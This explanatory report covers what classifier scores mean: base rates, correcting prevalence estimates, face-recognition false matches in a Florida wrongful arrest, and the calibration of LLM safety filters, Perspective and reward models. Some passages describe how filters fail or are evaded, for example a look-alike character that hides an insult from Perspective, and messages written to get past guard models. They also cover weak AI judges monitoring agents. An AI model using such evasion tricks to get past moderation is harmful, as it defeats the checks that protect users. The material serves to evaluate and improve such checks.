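By tallying the messages they open, reviewers could discover that only about 8% of those scored 0.90 are harmful, but not how many harmful messages the filter missed. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-score filter flags 1,080 of the 10,000 messages and passes 8,920, of which 10 are harmful. If 200 of the other passed messages were a new kind of harmful request that always scores 0.10, the review queue would still contain 90 harmful messages out of 1,080, but the filter would be missing 210 harmful messages instead of 10.

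To tell these situations apart, someone has to read messages that the filter passed. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful message in the first situation and about 24 in the second. A sample that size can reveal a large failure, but it is too small to count rare misses accurately. Even if it contained no harmful messages, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, or about 27 of the 8,920.

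The selection can also affect the filter itself if the developer retrains it on the reviewers' decisions. Then 8% of the new training messages will be harmful instead of 1%, and none will be messages that the old filter missed. The base-rate formula can correct for the higher proportion of harmful messages, but not for the absence of the kinds the old filter missed.

### Estimating how much harm there is

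Managers would overestimate how much harmful traffic the chatbot receives if they relied on the number of flags or the average score. When 1% of messages are harmful, the two-score filter flags 10.8% of all messages and gives an average score of 0.19. If a filter is calibrated for its current traffic, its average score equals the base rate, but this filter was calibrated on different data. A forum post, *model scores is a questionable concept*, describes the same problem in a real project, where a model built on balanced data gave an average score far above the true share of positives.

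Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that judge text. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting the flagged share $p$ into correct flags and false alarms:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

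Here $\theta$ is the true share of harmful messages, $q_1$ is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ is the share of harmless messages that it passes (its specificity). Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

A better filter might judge 90% of harmful and 98% of harmless messages correctly and flag 3% of all traffic. The estimated harmful share of traffic is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 messages, about 114 are harmful. The filter flags 102 of them along with 198 harmless messages, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Changes in the number of flags can also mislead, because a rise in the flagged share from 3% to 4% would double the estimate to 2.3%.

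The estimate depends heavily on the 98%. If the developer measured that figure on 1,000 harmless test messages, it is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, and the true share of harmful traffic could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%. Many test sets are smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs. The model was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. With those error rates, the correction gives zero or less whenever the model calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, a cutoff calculated from its three mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs. The paper repeatedly resamples the error rates so that the final estimate reflects their uncertainty.

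A negative share of harmful messages is impossible, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, so analysts usually replace it with zero. When the condition is rare, this replacement makes the method overestimate on average, because it raises negative estimates without lowering those that are too high. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this bias when at most 5% of people had been infected and the test came back negative for at most 95% of uninfected people. A weak filter also brings the bottom of the fraction close to zero, so small errors in the top produce large errors in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this and adds that reusing the error rates on another model's outputs assumes that they stay the same.

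*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI judge checked conversations handled by transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true failure rate. That is right if the judge can't detect the kind of failure that occurred. But if it had an independent one-in-five chance of catching each failure, flagging nothing would be informative, because it would miss 20 failures in a row only about 1% of the time. The paper also treats any flag rate from such a judge as an undercount. This is true only when misses outnumber false alarms, which isn't the case for the filter that flagged 3% of traffic.

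Saerens and colleagues offer another method, which uses the scores themselves. It starts with the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as a new estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. For the two-score filter, the first three estimates are 19%, 9% and 6%, and they eventually reach 1%. Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average, and the older method, which for two classes is the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimated 18.1%. They had measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where networks tend to make fewer mistakes, which probably explains part of the older method's error. Both methods were more accurate than assuming the 50% share from training, but an error of 5 percentage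 points would be serious where the true share is 1%.

### Lookalikes in a large gallery

A police search of a face gallery is an extreme base-rate problem. Out of millions of images, at most a few show the person in the probe image, and often none do. In slides from September 2025, Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, distinguishes searches that return only candidates above a threshold from investigative searches, which have no threshold and return the highest-scoring candidates for an investigator to review, however low their scores. An investigative search therefore returns a list even when the person isn't in the gallery, and in that case every candidate on the list is wrong.

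A high score doesn't rule this out, because a larger gallery contains more people who happen to look like the person in the probe. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a formula for searches that compare the probe with each image separately. If a single comparison with the wrong person exceeds the threshold with probability $f$, then the chance of at least one false match among $N$ images is

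$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

If $f$ is one in a million, the chance of a false match is 0.05% in a gallery of 500 images and 63% in a gallery of a million. With 38.5 million images, a false match is practically certain. For most algorithms, the chance grows with the gallery, but NIST notes that a significant minority adjust their scores so that gallery size makes little difference.

Agreement between algorithms helps, but the base rate still matters. Pangelinan and colleagues ran each search with ten versions of the same software that differed only in their starting weights. When the person was in the gallery and the photo was clear, all ten almost always chose that person. When the person was absent, the ten versions chose about four different people on average. But in one gallery, all ten agreed on the same wrong person in nearly 6% of searches for someone who wasn't there. If one search in ten were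 for someone in that gallery, about a third of the unanimous answers would be wrong.

Showing the match to a witness may not catch the error. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), participants studied a face and then looked for it in lineups of six photos. In some lineups, the "suspect" was the best wrong match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images, while the other five photos stayed the same. Larger galleries made participants more likely to pick a wrong person, and more confident when they did. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, so the size of the effect may differ for other groups. Its largest gallery was also far smaller than those the police search.

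### A "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, became a suspect through such a search. Most of the details come from *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, filed on his behalf. The complaint presents one side's allegations, but it quotes police notes and the warrant.

In November 2023, a man tried to get a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen. According to the complaint, a sheriff's sergeant then ran these photos, or others of similar quality, through FACES, a system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022. The investigator wrote in their notes, "The photos revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon." The application for an arrest warrant included the same sentence.

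Trade publication Biometric Update, in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, calls the 93% a similarity score and reports that FACES runs algorithms from the company Idemia. A similarity score describes how alike two faces are on the software's own scale. The complaint also states that 93% was not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. Calculating that probability would require knowing how often searches with that score find the right person when the photo is this poor and the gallery this large. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't even tell the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

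A restaurant manager then picked Dillon out of six photos and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The warrant application presented this as a second identification. Two pieces of evidence can raise the odds much further than one, but only if they are independent. These were not, because Dillon was in the lineup as a result of the software finding him similar to the suspect. Other evidence pointed away from him. He lived more than 300 miles away, but the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not recorded his vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. According to the complaint, the application left out this evidence.

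Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) confirms that the charges were dropped and reports that his record has been wiped. The police department already had a written rule that FACES results were "strictly investigative leads", but the rule didn't specify what further evidence officers needed. Argueta and colleagues quote a 2026 Indiana law that goes further, forbidding a lineup after a face recognition match unless other evidence supports the suspicion.

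Other cases have followed. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, spent more than 50 days in jail over a Jacksonville crime he didn't commit. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists arrests in Phoenix in 2024 and in New York, Tennessee and Orlando in 2025. Dillon's complaint reports 15 publicly known cases in the United States, more than half of which involved a witness picking the wrongly matched person from a lineup.

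These cases don't give an error rate. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and most of them presumably never lead to an arrest. Wrongful arrests also become known only when someone shows that the match was wrong. Dillon could point to a home 300 miles away, but a lookalike who lived near the restaurant and sometimes ate there would have found it much harder to disprove the match.

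## What do the scores of safety filters mean?

The filter in the earlier examples turned each message into a single raw output. Many current filters are instead language models trained to read a content policy and a message, then write "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the category of harm. The score comes from the step just before the filter writes this verdict.

### From a one-word verdict to a score

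At that moment the model has a raw output for every token (a word or part of a word) it could write next, often more than 100,000. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers turn these into a score. They keep only the raw outputs for the two verdict tokens and rescale them with the softmax so that they sum to one.

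The rescaling discards how likely the model was to give either verdict. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 90% and "safe" 10%, the score is 0.90. If it gives them 9% and 1%, and the other 90% goes to words such as "Sorry" or "This", the score is still 0.90, even though the model would most likely have written something else. This should be rare in a filter trained to give only two answers, but it is a bigger risk when a developer uses a general-purpose chatbot as the filter.

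A score also reflects the filter's own bias toward "safe" or "unsafe", regardless of the message. Liu and colleagues tested for this bias by sending filters a blank space. The first version of Meta's Llama Guard gave it a score of about 0.25 for "unsafe", WildGuard gave it 0.005, and the stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis filter gave it 0.71. A reviewer who sees 0.71 from that Aegis filter therefore can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects the message or the filter's bias. Replacing the blank space with the single word "unsafe" raised Llama Guard's score from about 0.25 to 0.82.

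A safety filter's score for a chatbot's response can partly reflect the user's message. Liu and colleagues took real messages from users, replaced the chatbot's response to each with a blank space, and asked Llama Guard 3 to judge the response. The average score for "unsafe" was 0.84 when the user's message was harmful and 0.37 when it was harmless.

Whether a language model flags a text can depend on which letter stands for flagging. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had general-purpose language models answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to let it through, then swapped the letters. In four of twelve tests, models that had mostly flagged harmless texts now mostly missed harmful ones, or the reverse.

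### What providers tell developers

Developers who use Google's language models through the Gemini API can turn on filters that rate a text's probability of being unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the filters block text based on this probability, not on how severe the content is. It gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be more likely to be unsafe, but a developer might consider the second more severe. A filter set to block only text rated "high" could therefore let through the more severe sentence.

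According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google's cloud platform gives each category of harm a probability score and a severity score. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and fall into four levels. In the sample output, a response blocked for dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium). For hate speech, the same response has a probability score of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity score of 0.28 (low).

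Separate numbers make it harder to mistake likelihood for severity, but the developer still has to know which score the filter uses. By default, the programming interface blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. At the strictest setting, it would block the sample response for hate speech because of its severity score alone. The platform's web console uses only the probability score, so its strictest setting would not block that response for hate speech. The guide also gives no frequencies for the probability score, so a developer can't use it to tell how many responses scored 0.95 are actually dangerous.

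OpenAI offers a free moderation model that scores text and images in 13 categories. It once warned developers in its documentation not to interpret the scores as probabilities, and Liu and colleagues left such services out of their study for a similar reason. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, no longer includes the warning and describes each score as the "model's confidence that the input contains content in the category". OpenAI doesn't claim there that 80% of inputs scoring 0.8 are real violations, though the wording makes it easy to read the score that way.

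OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model, and tells developers that policies relying on the scores "may need recalibration over time". To recalibrate, a company would have to label a new sample of its own traffic and choose its thresholds again. It might not know when to do this, because the model's name, omni-moderation-latest, stays the same after an upgrade. Google avoids this problem on its cloud platform by leaving a released model's filter unchanged and changing only the filters for later models.

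In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether to let through flagged images that scored below 50%, such as one the model had flagged for violence at 0.35. They also asked whether 50% for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt, which is a question about severity. A reply explained that OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds and that they aren't 0.50. The thresholds also seem to differ between categories. In the sample output in OpenAI's guide, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence at 0.86 but doesn't flag it for graphic violence at 0.38, though the user's image was flagged for violence at 0.35.

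The user was also considering zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors, and the image had scored 0 in that category. But OpenAI's model checks only text for such content and returns 0 for an image sent on its own, so the score was not evidence that the image was acceptable.

### The Perspective API

Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service, is one of the most influential filters. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes it as a way to help news organisations that wanted readers to discuss their articles. Finding the abusive comments among millions took so much time and money that many sites had closed their comment sections.

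The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* shows how a newsroom could use the score. Talk, the project's comment system, had a default threshold of 0.8. Someone whose comment scored higher got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the revision still scored above the threshold, it went to a moderator, who saw a "Toxic Probability Score" next to the comment and decided whether to publish it.

Perspective's documentation said that a score of 0.8 meant 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. By that definition, the score depends on who those people are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* had 17,280 people rate comments and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The same comment could therefore be a 0.8 for one site's readers and a 0.6 for another's.

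Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) go further in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, arguing that the scores don't correspond to any real-world quantity, whether prevalence, severity or agreement among raters. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, which they cite, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. This fits badly with the "8 out of 10" reading, because the share of readers who object to "You are an idiot" doesn't depend on how many other comments are toxic. The mix does affect the chance that a comment is toxic, so a 0.8 that is right for half-toxic data would be far too high on a site where few comments are toxic.

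The argument shows that nobody should assume the "8 out of 10" reading, but not how wrong that reading was. Finding out would require comparing the scores with the share of readers who objected, but Hartmann and colleagues rely on the documentation instead. They also suggest that classifier scores generally don't represent frequencies. That claim is too broad, because a developer can calibrate a classifier to frequencies and check the result.

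Their survey of earlier research gives more direct evidence that the scores could mislead. One study found that an abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Another found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a threat at the end of a long comment would not have affected the score. The documentation did not mention this limit. Fortune (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. Identity words like these often appeared in abusive comments in the training data, and the model had learned to treat them as a sign of abuse. The score was also easy to manipulate. AlgorithmWatch found that "Your comment is stupid and wrong" scored 93%, but that replacing the "d" with a character that looks the same kept the model from detecting the insult.

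Jigsaw corrected some of these mistakes by retraining the model, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring, in February 2023, about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number of fragments scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average score from 0.29 to 0.19.

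Some scores moved across most of the scale. A fragment with a strong swear word went from 0.11 to 0.89, and a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01. These are among the largest changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found, and in both cases the later score is clearly better. But the texts stayed the same, so anyone who took the scores as measurements of them would wrongly conclude that they had changed.

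The updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models by how much toxic text they produced, and it kept each model's Perspective scores from the time of testing. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the same texts, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcing updates, but warned there that scores could change without notice.

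There is still a strong case that Perspective was useful. Talk only needed scores that ranked comments well enough to pick out those worth a second look, and a moderator made the final decision. A newsroom could choose its threshold by reading its own comments, whatever the score meant. The service was free, responded within a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Hartmann and colleagues cite tests on real-world data in which it detected hate speech better than academic models, although its results were poor. They also acknowledge that their critique may underrate the settings where it worked well. Many of its faults are publicly known because Jigsaw published its data and its own tests for bias, which few competitors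 did.

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Newsrooms that use Perspective will have to find a new filter and set a new threshold. Researchers have a harder problem, because nobody will be able to check a published result by rescoring the texts. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that had used it to filter training data. To preserve part of the record, they released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

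### How well calibrated are safety filters?

Developers can download and test many newer filters, which Perspective's users could not do. Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of these filters' calibration in 2024, covering nine filters and 12 public test sets. The table shows the filters' expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over test sets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Three of the filters judge only responses.

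| Filter | ECE on users' messages (%) | ECE on chatbots' responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 (12.2–34.7) | 23.2 (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis, stricter version | 22.7 (8.0–50.5) | 26.1 (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis, more permissive version | 22.0 (8.2–59.4) | 19.4 (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) |
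| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) |

The ranges matter more than the averages to a company choosing a filter. WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4% on one set of messages and 33.8% on another, so the company could learn little from a single published figure about how the filter would do on its own traffic. Llama Guard had the highest ECE in the table, 68.1%, on a set of harmful requests, so it must have called a large share of them safe with high confidence.

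Liu and colleagues measured each filter's confidence in its verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most verdicts had a confidence between 90% and 100%, so most messages had an "unsafe" score above 0.9 or below 0.1. A reviewer sorting a queue by such scores would find most of it crowded at the top, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would change few decisions. The filters were generally less well calibrated on messages that users wrote to get past them.

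A filter's calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. On a separate set of responses, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% for those written by Llama 2 and 49.4% for those written by a model called Solar. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore have to recalibrate its filter.

### What recalibration repaired

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections, none of which solved the problem. One was temperature scaling, for which they chose each filter's temperature on one small test set and applied it to the other test sets. This lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine filters, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and raised it for MD-Judge.

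Contextual calibration needs no labelled messages. The developer scores a blank message, divides each later score by the blank's score for the same verdict, and rescales the two results to sum to one. This lowered the average error on users' messages for five of the six filters that judge them. But it raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%, probably because WildGuard gives a blank message an "unsafe" score of only 0.005. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies a score by 200, so a message that originally scored 0.01 ends up at 0.67 after rescaling. The third method, batch calibration, estimates the filter's bias toward one verdict from a batch of unlabelled messages. It usually did worse than contextual calibration on users' messages.

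Even with the best method for each filter, the average error on users' messages fell by only 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Two years later, Hu got much better results from temperature scaling, which cut the ECE of six general-purpose models acting as filters by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models were different, but Hu also fitted each model's temperature on half of the test items and checked it on the other half, so the two sets were alike. Liu and colleagues also saw a large gain on the set they had used for fitting, where Llama Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. On the set of harmful requests, the same temperature lowered it only from 68.1% to 66.7%. Recalibration therefore seems to work well for a company that can label some of its own traffic and much less well for one that relies on someone else's test set.

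Hu's corrections were large because the scores were so overconfident. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.56. But the correction changed no decisions, so the model still flagged 85% of harmless texts.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a good filter either. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful texts. Its confidence scores were also of limited help in deciding which texts to send to human reviewers. If reviewers took the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest would fall from 17% to 8%, and OLMo's from 32% to 25%.

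Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated scores were better calibrated than the token-based scores for all six models, but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A company might reasonably use the token-based scores to order its review queue and another method to estimate how many of the flagged texts are harmful. This isn't possible with some commercial models. OpenAI, for example, hides the token probabilities of gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu could not calculate its token-based calibration error.

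### Newer filters

Later filters are not consistently better calibrated than earlier ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 filters on seven test sets. Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, and did much worse on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but had an ECE of 13.8%. ECE still varied widely between test sets, from 3.2% to 26.9% for that filter.

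These figures look better than those from 2024, but the two studies are hard to compare. Both tested Llama Guard 3 on the ToxicChat test set, where Liu and colleagues found an error of 14.5% and Lek and colleagues found 7.7%. Differences in the instructions or in how the researchers grouped the scores might explain the gap. Because results for the same filter on the same test set can differ by nearly a factor of two, small differences between filters in separate studies mean little.

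Lek and colleagues ran their tests to show the advantages of their own filter, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average error, 8.8%. It scores a message by hiding some of the words and predicting them twice, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, rather than by reading the message and predicting the word "unsafe". The score depends on which assumption makes the hidden words more likely, so evidence from the whole message counts.

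*ProbGuard* (2026) instead trains a filter to estimate, from the beginning of a chatbot's response, the risk that the rest will be unsafe, so that a company can stop the response early. The training targets are risks calculated from the chatbot's own output probabilities. The score therefore has a clearer meaning than "confidence", since it refers to what a particular chatbot is likely to write next, although someone still has to define "unsafe".

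LLaDA-Guard's score also has a clear meaning, but the formula that turns the comparison into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. A company would still have to correct the scores for the share of unsafe messages in its own traffic.

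## What do the scores of reward models and AI graders mean?

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses so that developers can train the chatbot or pick the best of several answers. Unlike a safety filter's score, a reward model's score doesn't refer to a yes-or-no question. It is a number such as 3.2 or −0.7, with no upper or lower limit. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Only the gap between two scores for the same prompt has a fixed meaning. It estimates how likely people are to choose one response over the other.

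### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a positive strength $\theta$ and assumes that the chance of people preferring the first response is its share of the total strength:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{\theta_1}{\theta_1 + \theta_2}$$

The odds are then $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. This is an assumption about people's preferences, and it can be wrong.

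A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers treat its output as the logarithm of the strength and call it the reward, $r$. Replacing each $\theta$ with $e^r$ and dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Applying the sigmoid to the difference between two responses' rewards gives the implied chance that people prefer the first response. Rewards of 3.2 and 1.2 differ by 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, so the implied chance is 88%. Rewards of 103.2 and 101.2 give the same chance because they also differ by 2.

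*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain reward models are, gives the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the response the rater chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. If the first response has a reward of 3.2 and the second 1.2, the loss is 0.13 if the rater chose the first and 2.13 if they chose the second. As with a safety filter's training penalty, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the first response matches the share of raters who chose it.

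Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the loss also stays the same if every response to a prompt gets an extra constant $c(x)$, which can differ from prompt to prompt:

$$\bigl[r(x, y^+) + c(x)\bigr] - \bigl[r(x, y^-) + c(x)\bigr] = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

Suppose two answers to a cooking question get 3.2 and 1.2, and two answers to a tax question get 0.5 and −1.5. If we added 50 to both tax scores, they would fit the raters' choices just as well. So a developer can't conclude that the 3.2 cooking answer is better than the 0.5 tax answer. A rule such as "reject every response below 1" might be strict on one prompt and lenient on another.

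In practice one network scores all the prompts, so the constants aren't random, but they depend on things like the network's starting weights and not on the raters' choices. Some developers add a penalty that pulls the average of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. This keeps the scores from drifting, but it doesn't make them a scale of quality, because a pair of excellent responses will average about the same as a pair of terrible ones.

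### What the 88% refers to

The 88% is a forecast of which answer raters will choose, and doesn't directly measure truth or quality. If raters tend to like confident, well-formatted answers, an 88% forecast that they will choose a false answer over a true one can be correct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such features can explain raters' choices. On MT-Bench, a public set of comparisons, predictors that used only the surface form of the two responses matched 67.4% of the human votes, where guessing would match about half. Some of that agreement may be legitimate, since a better answer can also differ in form.

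Like a filter's score of 0.5, the 88% can reflect either a divided public or an unsure model. More training data would help a model that is unsure because it has seen too few similar comparisons, but it wouldn't change a real split of 88 to 12 among people.

To separate the two, developers often train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their starting weights or training samples, and measure how much their rewards vary. They use the average as the reward and a multiple of the spread as the interval around it. If two responses have rewards of 3.2 ± 0.5 and 1.2 ± 0.5, the gap is between 1 and 3, and the chance that people prefer the first response is between 73% and 95%. If the rewards are 3.2 ± 1.5 and 1.2 ± 1.5, the gap is between −1 and 5, and the chance is between 27% and 99%. The best guess is 88% in both cases, but the intervals around the two rewards overlap only in the second.

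The arbitrary zero can ruin this calculation. Suppose one model in an ensemble gives the two responses rewards of 3.2 and 1.2, and another gives them 103.2 and 101.2. Both models imply the same 88% probability that the first response is preferred, yet the standard deviation of their rewards for that response is about 71. This is why *RewardUQ* calls the centring penalty crucial and says developers often overlook it.

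It compared two kinds of ensemble and two methods that get a spread from a single model. The researchers trained each on three sets of human and AI preferences, with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs. No method was best throughout. The choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying language model and whether that model had already been trained as a reward model, a step most earlier work had skipped. For the two model sizes whose calibration the paper closely examines, the ECE was below 10%. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 50%, and it was slightly overconfident when they were further from 50%.

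The intervals also had a low average error, below 1%, but the measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the interval, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. The paper's overall ranking does penalise methods that are rarely confident. RewardBench gives only one preferred response per pair, so it can't show whether raters would have split 88 to 12 on that pair or agreed unanimously. The test therefore doesn't show how well any of these methods separates disagreement among people from the model's uncertainty.

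In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that raters may split evenly between two responses because they are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters notice. For example, an answer might be fluent but subtly misleading. The Bradley–Terry model assigns nearly equal rewards in both cases, and all the models in an ensemble could agree on those rewards. Narrow intervals would then make the mistake look like a well-established tie.

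Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is worst. With suitable numbers, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easier to see next to B than next to A. Most people choose the better response in every pair. But when raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest reward to the response with the most total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 in total and B wins 128, so B gets the higher reward.

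Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and found more of it than chance would explain. No set of single scores could reproduce those votes. Uneven attention could explain the pattern, but so could differences in voters' tastes or in the kinds of questions. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate what people value from what they notice, so more votes wouldn't settle which explanation is right. Other signals, such as how long a rater takes, might help.

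### How well calibrated are reward models?

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each question has four responses, one of which is correct. The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to four responses by setting each one's chance of being best equal to its share of their total strength. The researchers pooled these chances over all the questions and compared them with how often the responses were correct. This tested whether a forecast of preference also works as a forecast of correctness.

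Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though the calibration and accuracy rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for questions about safety and for spotting answers that miss the point, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, whereas quality in the other categories is more a matter of degree.

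A low ECE doesn't guarantee accuracy here either, since a model that gave all four responses a 25% chance every time would have an ECE of zero. The formula printed in the appendix is also ambiguous. It divides each response's reward by the sum of the four rewards, which is right if "reward" means the strength $\theta$. If it means the raw output, the result depends on where the scale's arbitrary zero is. With two responses, rewards of 3.2 and 1.2 would give the first a 73% chance, but rewards of 103.2 and 101.2 would give it barely more than 50%.

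Two other groups report low calibration errors for reward models that don't rely on Bradley–Terry training. For *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to grade each response by what the user wrote next, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and the reward is the expected grade. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to the grades 1 to 9. It still learns from comparisons, by raising the probability that the chosen response gets a higher grade than the rejected one. In a second version, the researchers also labeled responses "bad", "normal" or "good" and trained the model to grade them 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 accordingly.

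| Reward model | ECE (%) | What the scores had to match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier model | 8.81 | The better response of two in RM-Bench | Peng and colleagues |
| WildReward | 2.76 | The better response of two in RM-Bench | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, without reward training | 26.72 | Labels of bad, normal or good | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* |
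| The same model, trained on comparisons | 10.62 | Labels of bad, normal or good | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* |
| The same model, with quality labels added | 5.18 | Labels of bad, normal or good | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* |

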